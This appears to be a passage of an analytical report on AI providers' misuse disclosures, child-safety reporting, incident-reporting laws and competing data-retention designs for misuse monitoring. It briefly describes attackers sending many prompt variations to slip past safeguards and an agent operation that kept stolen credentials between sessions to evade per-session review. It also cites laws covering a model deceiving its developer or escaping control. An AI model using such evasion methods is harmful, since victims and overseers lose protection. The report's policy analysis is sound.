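Anthropic also doesn't say how many bans were for hacking, fraud or anything else. Published research covers little of the total. Even if Anthropic had banned all 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied for hacking in the second half of 2025, they would make up only about 1 in 1,700 of its bans in those months. The study left some hackers out, and an outsider can't tell whether the full number of hackers is 2,000 or 200,000.

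A breakdown by official reason would help, though it would still hide cases like the toxin researchers, whom Anthropic banned over their location.

### What other companies count

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no total for banned accounts. The company's threat reports mention bans, but only in the cases it chooses to describe.

The nearest equivalent to a ban total is in the data that OpenAI publishes under European law on its actions against content and accounts in the EU. Adding up these actions would not give the number of banned users. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company classifies warnings as suspensions and counts each action separately when one piece of content leads to several. A user who was warned and then banned could therefore be counted twice.

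The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, compared eight developers in late 2025 and listed ban statistics only for Anthropic. Google had published a report on the misuse of Gemini. Meta published regular reports about its social media platforms but not about its AI models, and xAI had not said whether it would publish misuse reports. For DeepSeek, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and Alibaba, the comparison lists the disclosures to the authorities that Chinese law requires, but no public misuse reports. It doesn't cover Microsoft or Mistral.

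### Child-safety reports

Child sexual abuse is the main kind of misuse that American law requires providers to report case by case. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a company that gains "actual knowledge" of an apparent offence must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The company may also report an offence that someone is planning, but doesn't have to.

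A company with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 the first time it knowingly fails to report child sexual abuse material, and up to $1 million after that. But Title 18, §2258A of the U.S. Code does not require providers to monitor users or scan for this material. A company that does neither will find little to report, so a low count may reflect weak monitoring.

OpenAI made 126,597 CyberTipline reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 75,027 a year earlier. The number of reports can exceed the number of offenders because OpenAI says it may file several reports about the same user or image, and it sends extra reports when it has more information about a serious case.

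The size of the increase also depends on whether one counts reports or pieces of content. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025), OpenAI made 947 reports covering 3,252 pieces of content in the first half of 2024, and 75,027 reports covering 74,559 pieces in the first half of 2025. The number of reports grew about 79-fold, and the number of pieces of content about 23-fold.

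Anthropic's figures are even harder to compare over time because the company changed what it counts. It reported 421 pieces of content to NCMEC in the second half of 2024, then 613, then 5,005. For the first half of 2026, it disclosed the number of reports, 15,079, but not the number of pieces of content.

Anthropic also changed how it detects child sexual abuse material. Until mid-2025, it described only hash-matching, which recognises known images. It has since added classifiers, and in early 2026 its classifier for previously unknown images led to 2,018 reports. Hash-matching led to 12,614, and another 193 concerned matters such as grooming, trafficking or immediate danger to a child. These figures add up to 14,825, which is 254 short of the total of 15,079, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

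OpenAI's total for early 2026 is more than eight times Anthropic's. ChatGPT has many more users and the companies may scan differently, so the totals can't be used to judge whose users behave worse.

### The reports from Amazon

One company's reports misled newspapers and politicians for months. NCMEC received 485,000 reports marked as related to generative AI in the first half of 2025, up from 67,000 in all of 2024. The New York Times wrote that AI-generated images of child abuse were flooding the internet, and a press release for a Senate bill cited the article.

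Pfefferkorn recounts in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that about 380,000 of those reports came from Amazon and that none involved an AI-generated image. Amazon had been checking its model training data against a database of known abuse images. It reported the matches on a form with a single "Generative AI" box, which companies tick for very different reasons.

Many of the matches were probably not abuse images. Amazon told Bloomberg that it used an "over-inclusive threshold" that produced a high percentage of false positives. This is the base-rate problem again, but here the false positives went to NCMEC, which has to pass reports on to police. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports didn't include the file or its hash.

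NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 1.5 million AI-related reports that year. Amazon's AI division submitted more than 1.1 million of them, which contained no usable information about an offender or victim. About 182,000 of the 1.5 million involved people who possessed AI-generated abuse images, made them or tried to, so using the full total as a count of such cases would overstate them about eightfold.

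According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page, over 145,000 of the 182,000 reports concerned users who had an AI system alter or otherwise process an abuse file, with no text prompt included in the report. More than 30,000 involved a file together with a prompt, and about 7,000 involved people who had made or possessed AI-generated images. In another 133,000 reports, not counted in the 182,000, NCMEC couldn't tell how anyone had used AI.

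A report is only useful to police if they can work out where the offence happened. NCMEC names xAI, Character Technologies and Invoke AI among the companies that failed to provide enough information to determine the location in more than half of their 2025 reports. It says xAI and Amazon improved markedly in early 2026. Google publishes how many reports it makes to NCMEC, but according to Ars Technica it doesn't say what share relates to AI.

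Changes in the law can also distort the totals. According to NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call*, reports of child sex trafficking rose from 5,976 in the first half of 2024 to 62,891 in the first half of 2025. NCMEC attributes the increase to the REPORT Act, a 2024 law that required companies to report such cases for the first time.

### Requests from governments

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 620 government requests for non-content data, such as a user's name, email address or payment details. It received another 146 for content, such as chats and files, and 28 emergency requests, which involve a danger of death or serious injury.

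Each of the three numbers nearly doubled or more than doubled in six months. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI had received 224 non-content requests, 75 content requests and 10 emergency requests. It provided data in response to 65% of the non-content requests and 83% of the content requests, but only one of the emergency requests. Its summary for 2026 doesn't include how often it provided data.

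Anthropic received far fewer requests in the second half of 2025. It met seven of 20 requests for non-content data and both requests for content. It received no emergency requests. In seven other cases, the authorities asked it only to preserve data while they sought a legal order.

These totals show how often governments request AI companies' records, not how often people misuse AI. If detectives obtain a murder suspect's chats to check an alibi, OpenAI counts a content request even if the suspect never misused ChatGPT. The totals also omit scammers who used ChatGPT if the police never connected them to it.

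Companies report American national security requests separately and may publish the number only as a range. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025. Anthropic publishes its range after a one-year delay and reported between 0 and 99 for 2024.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires online services to publish how they moderate content. This requirement can cover ordinary misuse, because it applies to action against material that is illegal or breaks a company's own terms. But the Act was written mainly for services that store or share what users post, and it fits chatbots poorly.

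Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai, from May to December 2025. It leaves out Anthropic's API, which the distillers used. The enforcement it counts includes web addresses that a search supplier blocks from Claude's results on Anthropic's behalf. A blocked address may be better evidence about the website than about the person searching. Anthropic says the official forms don't always suit a service like Claude.ai.

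OpenAI's report covers ChatGPT, its search function, the catalogue of custom chatbots, a developer forum and the first version of the video generator Sora. It sorts complaints by the violation the complainant alleged, even if reviewers found a different one or none. OpenAI received no orders from EU member states under the Act in 2025.

The European Commission has designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", which puts it under the strictest rules of the EU's Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Services in this group must assess the risks they pose to society and pay for independent audits. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

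It is unclear how much this will reveal about misuse. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions to remain open until the Commission begins to supervise the service. One is presumably how far rules for a search engine apply when a user asks ChatGPT to write malware and never searches the web.

### Laws about serious incidents

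Other laws require AI developers to report serious incidents to a government. The table includes China's rule for comparison, although that rule covers much less serious events.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
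| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | The state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Unlawful content or misuse by a user | The relevant authorities | Promptly |

The two American laws will almost never apply to ordinary misuse. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve stolen model weights, a developer losing control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer. A user's misuse would most naturally fit the fourth, harm from a "catastrophic risk".

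A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, though developers may voluntarily report incidents involving smaller models.

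None of the misuse cases that providers have described seems to meet this test. Anthropic reported no harm from the research in its biology cases. In the hacking cases, people chose the targets, and no published estimate of the damage comes near $1 billion. The Tumbler Ridge killer used guns, and ChatGPT did not carry out the attack. A provider could therefore ban millions of accounts, some for serious crimes, without having to report any of them to California.

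If a qualifying incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a fine of up to $1 million.

The public would learn little from these reports. Developers submit them through a confidential portal, which Cal OES describes on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the law exempts the reports from public records requests. From January 2027, the state must produce a yearly summary that doesn't name anyone. If it receives only a few reports, officials may have to keep the summary vague to protect companies' secrets.

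New York uses the same definition of an incident, so its shorter deadline won't require developers to report any more cases of misuse. Davis Polk (2026), a law firm, notes that New York can fine large developers up to $3 million for repeated violations. The firm adds that no federal standard for reporting such incidents existed when the governor signed the final version of the law in March 2026.

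The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold for reporting. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents, including those in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to a single death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge could arguably qualify if it happened in the EU and investigators found that the chatbot had contributed to it. A phishing attempt would not qualify if the provider stopped it before anyone lost money.

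The voluntary code of practice explains how to meet this duty. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must look for incidents in sources such as news reports and research papers, and give users and other companies a way to report them. These sources could reveal incidents that a company's own monitoring missed. After the first report, the developer must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the problem, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. In late 2025, the institute found no published procedure for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

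China's rules come closest to a general duty to report misuse. According to the institute, Article 14 requires providers to remove unlawful content, correct the model if necessary, and report the incident and any misuse by users to the authorities. Article 14 sets no minimum number of victims. But Chinese law also forbids much political speech, so these reports may concern government critics as well as scammers.

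## The dispute over keeping business customers' data

Under zero data retention, a provider discards some business customers' prompts and answers once it has processed them, so it can't search them later for misuse. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both concluded that checking each request separately misses some serious misuse of their strongest models, but they disagreed about who should hold the records needed to detect it.

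### What one request can reveal

A classifier can check a request while the model answers it, which doesn't require anyone to keep the text afterwards. Software that uses an API often sends the earlier messages along with each new one, so the check can cover more than the latest message. A classifier can therefore catch a plain request for malware, or a conversation that moves from chemistry homework to poisoning somebody, but it doesn't have access to any other conversation.

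In a hypothetical example, a company sells software that writes letters for landlords, using a model it accesses through an API. One request is for a polite letter telling a tenant to pay the rent into a new bank account. Landlords sometimes change banks, so the classifier gives the request a low score. Over the next week, 400 similar requests arrive in separate conversations. Somebody is probably stealing rent if the letters carry the names of 90 landlords and the same account number, but if they all come from one large landlord, it has probably changed banks.

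A provider could look for such patterns without keeping the text. Anthropic, for example, keeps its safety classifiers' results even for customers whose prompts and answers it doesn't store. Weak signals can add up. If a request like this is twice as likely to come from a fraudster as from an honest customer, ten independent requests multiply the odds of fraud by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, raising them from 1 to 100,000 to about 1 to 98.

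But these requests aren't independent, because an honest landlord who changes banks also sends hundreds of letters. The scores would look the same in both cases, and only the names and the account number would differ. The provider could store a scrambled code for each account number instead of the text, but it would have to know in advance that account numbers mattered.

In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information over time.

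Anthropic gives examples of serious misuse that a single request may not reveal. Some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns may become visible only across many requests, and a stolen API key may be noticeable only from a sudden change in the account's behaviour. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent assigned tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions, so a reviewer who saw only one session would have seen only part of the attack.

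### Where zero data retention stops

Zero data retention has always covered less than its name suggests. Customers have to ask for it, and Anthropic turns it on for each organisation separately. It doesn't cover consumer plans or the ordinary Claude apps that businesses use, although Claude Code has its own version for some large customers.

Some features also can't work without storage. If a customer submits a batch of requests for Anthropic to process later, the company keeps the data for 29 days. It keeps uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block such features, so if a customer's employee uses one, the agreement can stop covering the data involved.

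OpenAI's zero data retention has similar gaps. OpenAI can also suspend it for a particular customer's use of particular models, after telling the customer in writing, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep whatever its classifiers flag and have staff read it, which it calls Safety Retention.

### From June to November 2026

Anthropic's rule took effect on June 9, 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires that prompts and answers for Mythos-class models, which include the Fable models, be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers the models. Individual users noticed no change because Anthropic already stored their chats. Businesses with zero data retention had to give it up wherever they wanted to use these models.

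Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", as quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

OpenAI responded on August 19 with *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The company wrote that some recent deployments had forced customers to let their provider keep sensitive content. It didn't name Anthropic, but Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared the two companies the same day.

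A day later, according to the technology news site The Stack, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic's technical staff wrote on X that Anthropic was also preparing to let customers hold their own data. The company announced the system on September 1 in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes this as a retreat after pushback from businesses. Anthropic says it developed the design with more than 100 customers, which it could hardly have done in the 13 days after OpenAI's announcement. The work had probably begun earlier, though competition may have sped it up.

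As a temporary concession, Anthropic also let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal business applications until the new system was ready. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that real-time classifiers and enforcement continued for these customers, and that the company could withdraw the option if someone misused it. Anthropic had called stored data necessary for detecting some threats, yet it was willing to do without it for these customers for a few months. It presumably thought they posed little risk, or that losing them would cost too much.

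Bonifacic (2026) reported on November 23, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards had entered public beta that month. The 30-day rule remains the default for customers who don't use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

### Who holds the text and who gets the alert

All three designs store prompts and answers. They differ in who holds this text and who acts on it.

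| | 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Anthropic's systems, or those of AWS or Google for customers who buy access there | Storage the customer controls, or OpenAI's storage with the customer's encryption keys | The customer's own cloud storage |
| Duration | 30 days, or longer after a flag or legal demand | OpenAI's announcement gives no period | A "rolling window"; Anthropic's announcement gives no length |
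| Readers | Automated systems and a few approved reviewers | Automated systems and the customer | Automated systems and the customer |
| Who handles an alert | The provider | The customer investigates, and OpenAI decides whether to act against the account | The customer |
| What the AI developer learns | The text, if a reviewer opens it | The type and severity of the suspected misuse | Anthropic's announcement mentions only alerts to the customer |

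Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and every access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Customers can limit the rule to one workspace, a separate compartment of their account. A law firm could use Fable 5.2 in that workspace to research published judgments and keep its clients' papers in another workspace with zero data retention, but its most sensitive work would then get an older, weaker model.

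With Private Safety Processing, automated systems compare related interactions and send OpenAI a short signal about the kind of activity they found. The customer gets the full alert. A customer that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can share some of the text to support an appeal. The exception for suspected child sexual abuse images still applies.

OpenAI can also require some customers to let it store their data. Its developer documentation describes an arrangement called Private Retention, which applies when OpenAI has told a customer in writing that a model is no longer eligible for zero data retention. OpenAI then keeps the customer's text in encrypted logs on systems it manages, and no person reviews them "unless required by applicable law". The policies of OpenAI and Anthropic therefore differ less than OpenAI's August announcement suggests.

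OpenAI says its staff have no copy of the keys to text that customers encrypt themselves, so they couldn't review that text even if a law required it. For staff to review such text under Private Retention, either the customer would have to unlock it or Private Retention would have to use different keys. OpenAI refers customers to an appendix of its technical white paper for more about this version.

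Customers also need a way to check that the monitoring program does only what the provider promises. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses two techniques for this. Confidential computing uses special hardware to shield data even from whoever runs the machine. Remote attestation lets a machine prove which software it is running. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates are difficult because a proof about one version of the program doesn't cover the next, and a provider has to update its detectors often to keep up with attackers.

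Enterprise Frontier Safeguards sends the customer a "Safety Case" when it detects a possible threat. Pogorelec reports that the case contains no prompts or answers, and that the customer's security team can collect it from the company's own storage or through an API. The team then has to look up the prompts and answers itself.

Anthropic's system offers customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review as separate options, so a company that chooses only the first may still have its data reviewed by Anthropic's staff. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's own version of the service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the data.

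### Why businesses want to hold the records

Many of the objecting businesses hold confidential information about others. Banks know about mergers before they are public, law firms hold privileged papers, and drug companies collect reports of side effects. Anthropic says many of its customers work under rules about who may see such material, and already have trained and cleared staff to review it. If another company starts storing the data, these customers may also have to notify all their own clients and change contracts. Anthropic's account is fairly believable, since the company had little reason to invent objections to its own rule.

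The law doesn't always forbid providers from storing sensitive data. Anthropic offers American healthcare organisations an arrangement for patient records that relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs instead of immediate deletion, and tells them they don't also need zero data retention. OpenAI also lets healthcare customers with the right contract process patient data under its retention schemes. For some firms, the obstacle may be their own contracts or internal rules, which they could change with some effort.

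A store of prompts is also worth stealing. If a bank sends 100,000 prompts a day, a 30-day store holds 3 million of them at any time. If each bank's store moves to its own cloud account, a thief who broke into Anthropic would no longer get every bank's records at once. But each store would be just as large, and the bank may protect it less well than Anthropic would. Both newer designs keep a copy of the text that might not exist under true zero data retention.

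Courts can also demand access to stored data. In 2025, The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence. On May 13, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

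The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and API customers without zero data retention. OpenAI said it didn't affect ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans. The two sides later agreed to end the general duty to preserve data, and Wang approved this on October 9, effective September 26. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved under the order and continue preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

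A court can override a provider's promise to delete a business's text after 30 days, even in a lawsuit that doesn't involve the business. If the business holds the text in its own storage, a court can still order its disclosure, but a litigant would normally have to ask the business for it. The business would then know about the demand and could oppose it in court.

### Why providers want a record they can open

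The newer designs suit a bank that worries about a thief or a dishonest employee. They suit a provider less well when the customer itself is the problem, because the customer would be investigating itself. The platform in Anthropic's biology cases, for example, used a service with zero data retention to hide what its scientists wrote.

OpenAI would at least learn the type and severity of the alert and could close the account. Anthropic's announcement doesn't say whether Anthropic also learns of a Safety Case, or what happens if the customer ignores one. Both companies limit these arrangements to customers they consider eligible, which reduces the risk but makes detection depend on the initial vetting.

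In Gogia's summary of the August dispute, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to receive an alert and leave the case with the customer. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic has moved close to OpenAI's position. It may have gone further, since its announcement mentions alerts only to the customer, while OpenAI also receives a signal.

Misuse that involves several customers is also hard to detect. If the letters to tenants had come through four software companies, each company's storage would hold only 100 of them, and only someone who could compare all four would see that the letters shared an account number. Anthropic and OpenAI both mention activity across accounts as a reason for monitoring. Neither explains in its announcement whether its new system can compare the accounts of different customers, whose text is stored separately under separate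 keys.

Old logs also help when a tip arrives late. If a security company identifies a criminal's server today, a provider that stores text can search the past month's logs for the server's address. Under the newer designs, the provider would need either the customer's help or an automated search that the customer's system allows.

Customers can benefit from a provider's investigations too. Anthropic says some of the recent misuse involved credentials stolen from businesses. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, customers now have to staff the alert queue themselves. Large banks already have people for this, but a small firm may have nobody who can recognise a break-in from an alert. If it also has no night shift, an agent may copy its client files before anyone reads the alert.

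There is little published evidence that the 30-day rule caught any misuse. Anthropic's September threat report covers the first months of the rule and describes only one case of misuse of the Fable and Mythos models. The report may describe so few cases because the rule deterred attackers, because the models' other safeguards stopped them, or because businesses with zero data retention rarely misuse the models. Anthropic hasn't published how many cases it would have missed without keeping these businesses' text, which would be the most direct evidence for its position.

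### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, which business prompts often contain. It requires a company to have a specific purpose for the data, to use no more than that purpose needs, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. It doesn't forbid monitoring for misuse or set a general limit on how many days data can be kept.

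A company also needs a legal basis for processing personal data. For security monitoring this is often "legitimate interests", which applies only if the processing is necessary and the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh the company's interest. If a provider could detect just as much misuse when customers stored the text, it would find it harder to argue that it needs to hold a copy.

The regulation also distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. Anthropic describes itself as the processor for the Claude API. Amazon is the processor for Claude on Amazon Bedrock.

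A processor that starts deciding the purposes for which data is used counts as a controller for that use and takes on a controller's duties. When Anthropic searches a bank's prompts for violations of Anthropic's own rules, it arguably does so for its own purposes as well as the bank's. A contract in which the bank instructs Anthropic to monitor would support treating Anthropic as a processor, but regulators look at who makes the decisions in practice.

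These rules also apply to the newer designs. Automated analysis counts as processing even if no person reads the text, and a customer that stores more text for monitoring has to justify and protect the extra copy. Processing health data and some other sensitive categories requires additional legal grounds. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at Gartner, told CBINEWS that designs like OpenAI's may comply with the GDPR and American health privacy law, depending on how companies implement them and what regulators advise.

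### How to test the newer designs

Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate for its new system. A useful test would run a newer design and a conventional system that uses logs held by the provider on the same traffic. Testers could generate that traffic themselves so that no real customer's text was at risk. They would include misuse that unfolds over many requests, along with harmless look-alikes, such as a landlord's notice of a real change of bank. The test would allow both systems the same number of false alarms.

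A fair test would compare the two processes as a whole, including the people. In one, the provider's investigators would read the stored text. In the other, the customer's staff would receive the alerts and decide what to do, since an alert can't stop misuse if nobody opens it. Testers would count a case as caught only if somebody took suitable action within a set time, such as a week.

If both systems face the same n cases, the difference between their detection rates depends only on the cases that one caught and the other missed:

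difference = (cases caught only with provider-held logs − cases caught only by the newer design) ÷ n

Suppose testers plant 200 cases. Both systems catch 140, the provider-held logs alone catch another 20, and the newer design alone catches another 10. The logs therefore catch 80% of the cases and the newer design 75%, a difference of 5 percentage points. The margin of error is also about 5 points, so the real difference could be close to zero or as large as 10 points. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,400 cases.

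An overall rate could hide the most important weaknesses, so testers should report separate results for misuse within one customer's account, misuse spread over several customers, and cases where a tip arrives only after the activity has ended. Some of the planted customers should also be culprits who ignore their alerts, because the newer designs might do as well as stored logs at catching a thief with a stolen key but much worse at catching a dishonest customer.

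A comparison could also use real traffic, since some businesses use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards while others remain under the 30-day rule. This would take less effort but give weaker evidence, because the two groups differ: banks with large security teams are more likely to want their own storage. Serious incidents may also be too rare to compare. If 1 business in 1,000 had one each month, a group of 200 would have one about every five months.

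OpenAI announced in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Assessors in that position could plant test accounts and see which alerts reached OpenAI, but they would need some customers to take part to learn what happens to alerts that go elsewhere.

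## Why usage and misuse statistics are rarely published

AI providers publish almost no figures on how common misuse is or how much of it they miss. The *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), from Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and campaign groups, found that providers report child sexual abuse material but that the prevalence of other misuse "remains unknown". The report is based on a review of more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports on 13 providers, according to Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes individual cases of AI-enabled crime as well established but data on their overall prevalence as limited.

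The table compares four missing figures with the closest thing providers have published.

| Missing figure | Closest published figure | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse per user or per million conversations | Anthropic's ban totals | No number of users, and no breakdown by type of misuse |
| Share of misuse that classifiers miss in live traffic | The 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's weapons classifier flagged in a trial | Limits the false alarms but says nothing about missed cases |
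| Misuse by product | The 80% of 832 banned hackers who had misused Claude Code | Covers only well-documented accounts that Anthropic caught |
| Misuse by business customers | Individual cases, such as attacks that used stolen API keys | No count of cases or customers |

### What the transparency indices measure

Two regular comparisons of AI companies cover disclosure. One, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores.

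Five of the indicators are about usage data, such as how much people use the model, for what, and in which countries. Companies averaged 25% on these. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 100%, IBM 80%, Anthropic 60% and OpenAI 20%. Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek scored zero.

A company can score well without publishing figures, because the researchers also give a point to a company that explains that it lacks the information and names who has it. IBM and Writer said they lacked important data from the businesses that run their models. No company gave detailed statistics on how much its models were used, so Writer probably earned at least one of its five points by explaining that it lacked the data.

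Another indicator covers statistics on how a company enforces its usage policy. Anthropic received full marks in that part of the index, so publishing the total number of bans seems to be enough to satisfy the indicator. None of the index's 100 indicators covers the rate of misuse.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The ten indicators for information sharing include publishing the model's system prompt, supporting various voluntary commitments, and reporting serious incidents, but none covers how common misuse is. Seven outside experts each graded the companies in all six areas, using evidence the institute collected up to June 3, 2026. In information sharing, Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+, and the other five (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) a D or D-.

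Companies therefore gain little in either index by publishing a misuse rate. They may also care less about the indices than they used to. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies the researchers contacted in 2025 agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

### Privacy and customers' secrets

Anthropic has described privacy as a "crucially important factor standing in the way" of understanding how people use AI models. Measuring misuse requires a person or a program to examine private conversations, so privacy is a good reason for staff to be careful about how they do it. Privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold the results, because if a provider reported that 40 in every million conversations involved phishing, nobody could identify the users from that figure.

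Under the privacy rules for its 2026 research pilot, Anthropic doesn't count facts about large groups of anonymous users, or findings that merely make the company look bad, as privacy harms. Its example is a cluster showing that many people ask Claude how to cheat on their partners. The rules become stricter as the group gets smaller and the subject more sensitive. Anthropic is less concerned about narrowing a cluster down to twenty real people who like swimming than about narrowing one down to twenty who want to end a relationship.

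By that standard, a provider could reasonably withhold the number of people in a small country who asked about nerve agents, but not a worldwide rate for fraud. Partnership on AI also concluded that providers that host their own services can track how and why people use those services without compromising privacy.

Protecting business customers' confidentiality is a stronger objection. Anthropic's rules treat it as a harm if outsiders can link an identifiable organisation to something it hasn't made public, such as a planned product. One company that declined to take part in the transparency index told Wan and colleagues that this type of transparency isn't appropriate for companies that sell mainly to other businesses. But the three companies with the highest overall scores in the index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses.

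Statistics on business customers can reveal information about a single company, because one customer can account for most of a figure. If a provider had 300 customers in the insurance industry and one of them sent 90% of the requests, a published rate of suspected fraud for "insurance" would mostly reflect that customer's rate, and its competitors might guess as much. Requiring a minimum number of customers per category wouldn't help, because 300 would easily meet it. For the same reason, national statistical offices suppress figures for industries that one or two firms dominate. A single rate for all business customers would rarely need suppressing, so confidentiality limits how finely a provider can break down its statistics but doesn't explain why it publishes none.

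### Competitors and attackers

Anthropic's most common reason for withholding information in the transparency index was competition. For 27 of the 100 indicators, it answered that the information was proprietary and withheld "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". It gave the same sentence whatever the subject, so it isn't much of an argument about usage in particular. Google gave more specific reasons, arguing, for example, that exact figures for computing power could reveal trade secrets if combined with other details of a model.

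A similar argument does apply to misuse statistics, though neither company made it. If a provider published both the number of phishing conversations it had confirmed and the rate, a rival could work out the total amount of use:

total conversations = confirmed cases ÷ rate

If a provider publishes both the number of misuse cases and the misuse rate, a rival can calculate the provider's total usage. For example, 12,000 cases at a rate of 4 per million uses means 3 billion uses. If the provider publishes both figures for each product, the rival can also calculate the usage of a coding agent or an API separately, which may be commercially sensitive. The provider can prevent this by publishing the rate without the number of cases.

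Providers also worry that publishing this information could help attackers. Anthropic gave this reason for withholding some of the misuse findings in its pilot. The Tech Coalition is an industry group that works on child safety. Its guidance, *Transparency reporting for generative AI*, warns companies not to publish details that offenders could exploit, but suggests that they consider reporting how many prompts their models rejected and which kinds of prohibited prompt were most common.

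How much a published figure could help scammers depends on what it measures. They learn nothing useful from the share of conversations that involve scams. But if a provider announced that its classifiers missed 60% of romance scams and only 10% of fake invoices, scammers would know which was more likely to get through. If the provider updated the figures every month, they could also see whether a new trick was working. A provider could reduce this risk by combining several types of fraud into one figure or by publishing the figures a year late.

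Companies can also use security to justify withholding more than they need to. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their models from theft, a subject on which secrecy might seem easy to defend. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both had cited security when declining to answer other questions.

### Unreliable figures

Some providers say they can't measure usage and misuse well enough. Google cited "measurement complexity" in some of its answers about how its models reach people and what effects they have. Anthropic warns that the clusters from its aggregate analysis can't support strong claims about how common a harm is.

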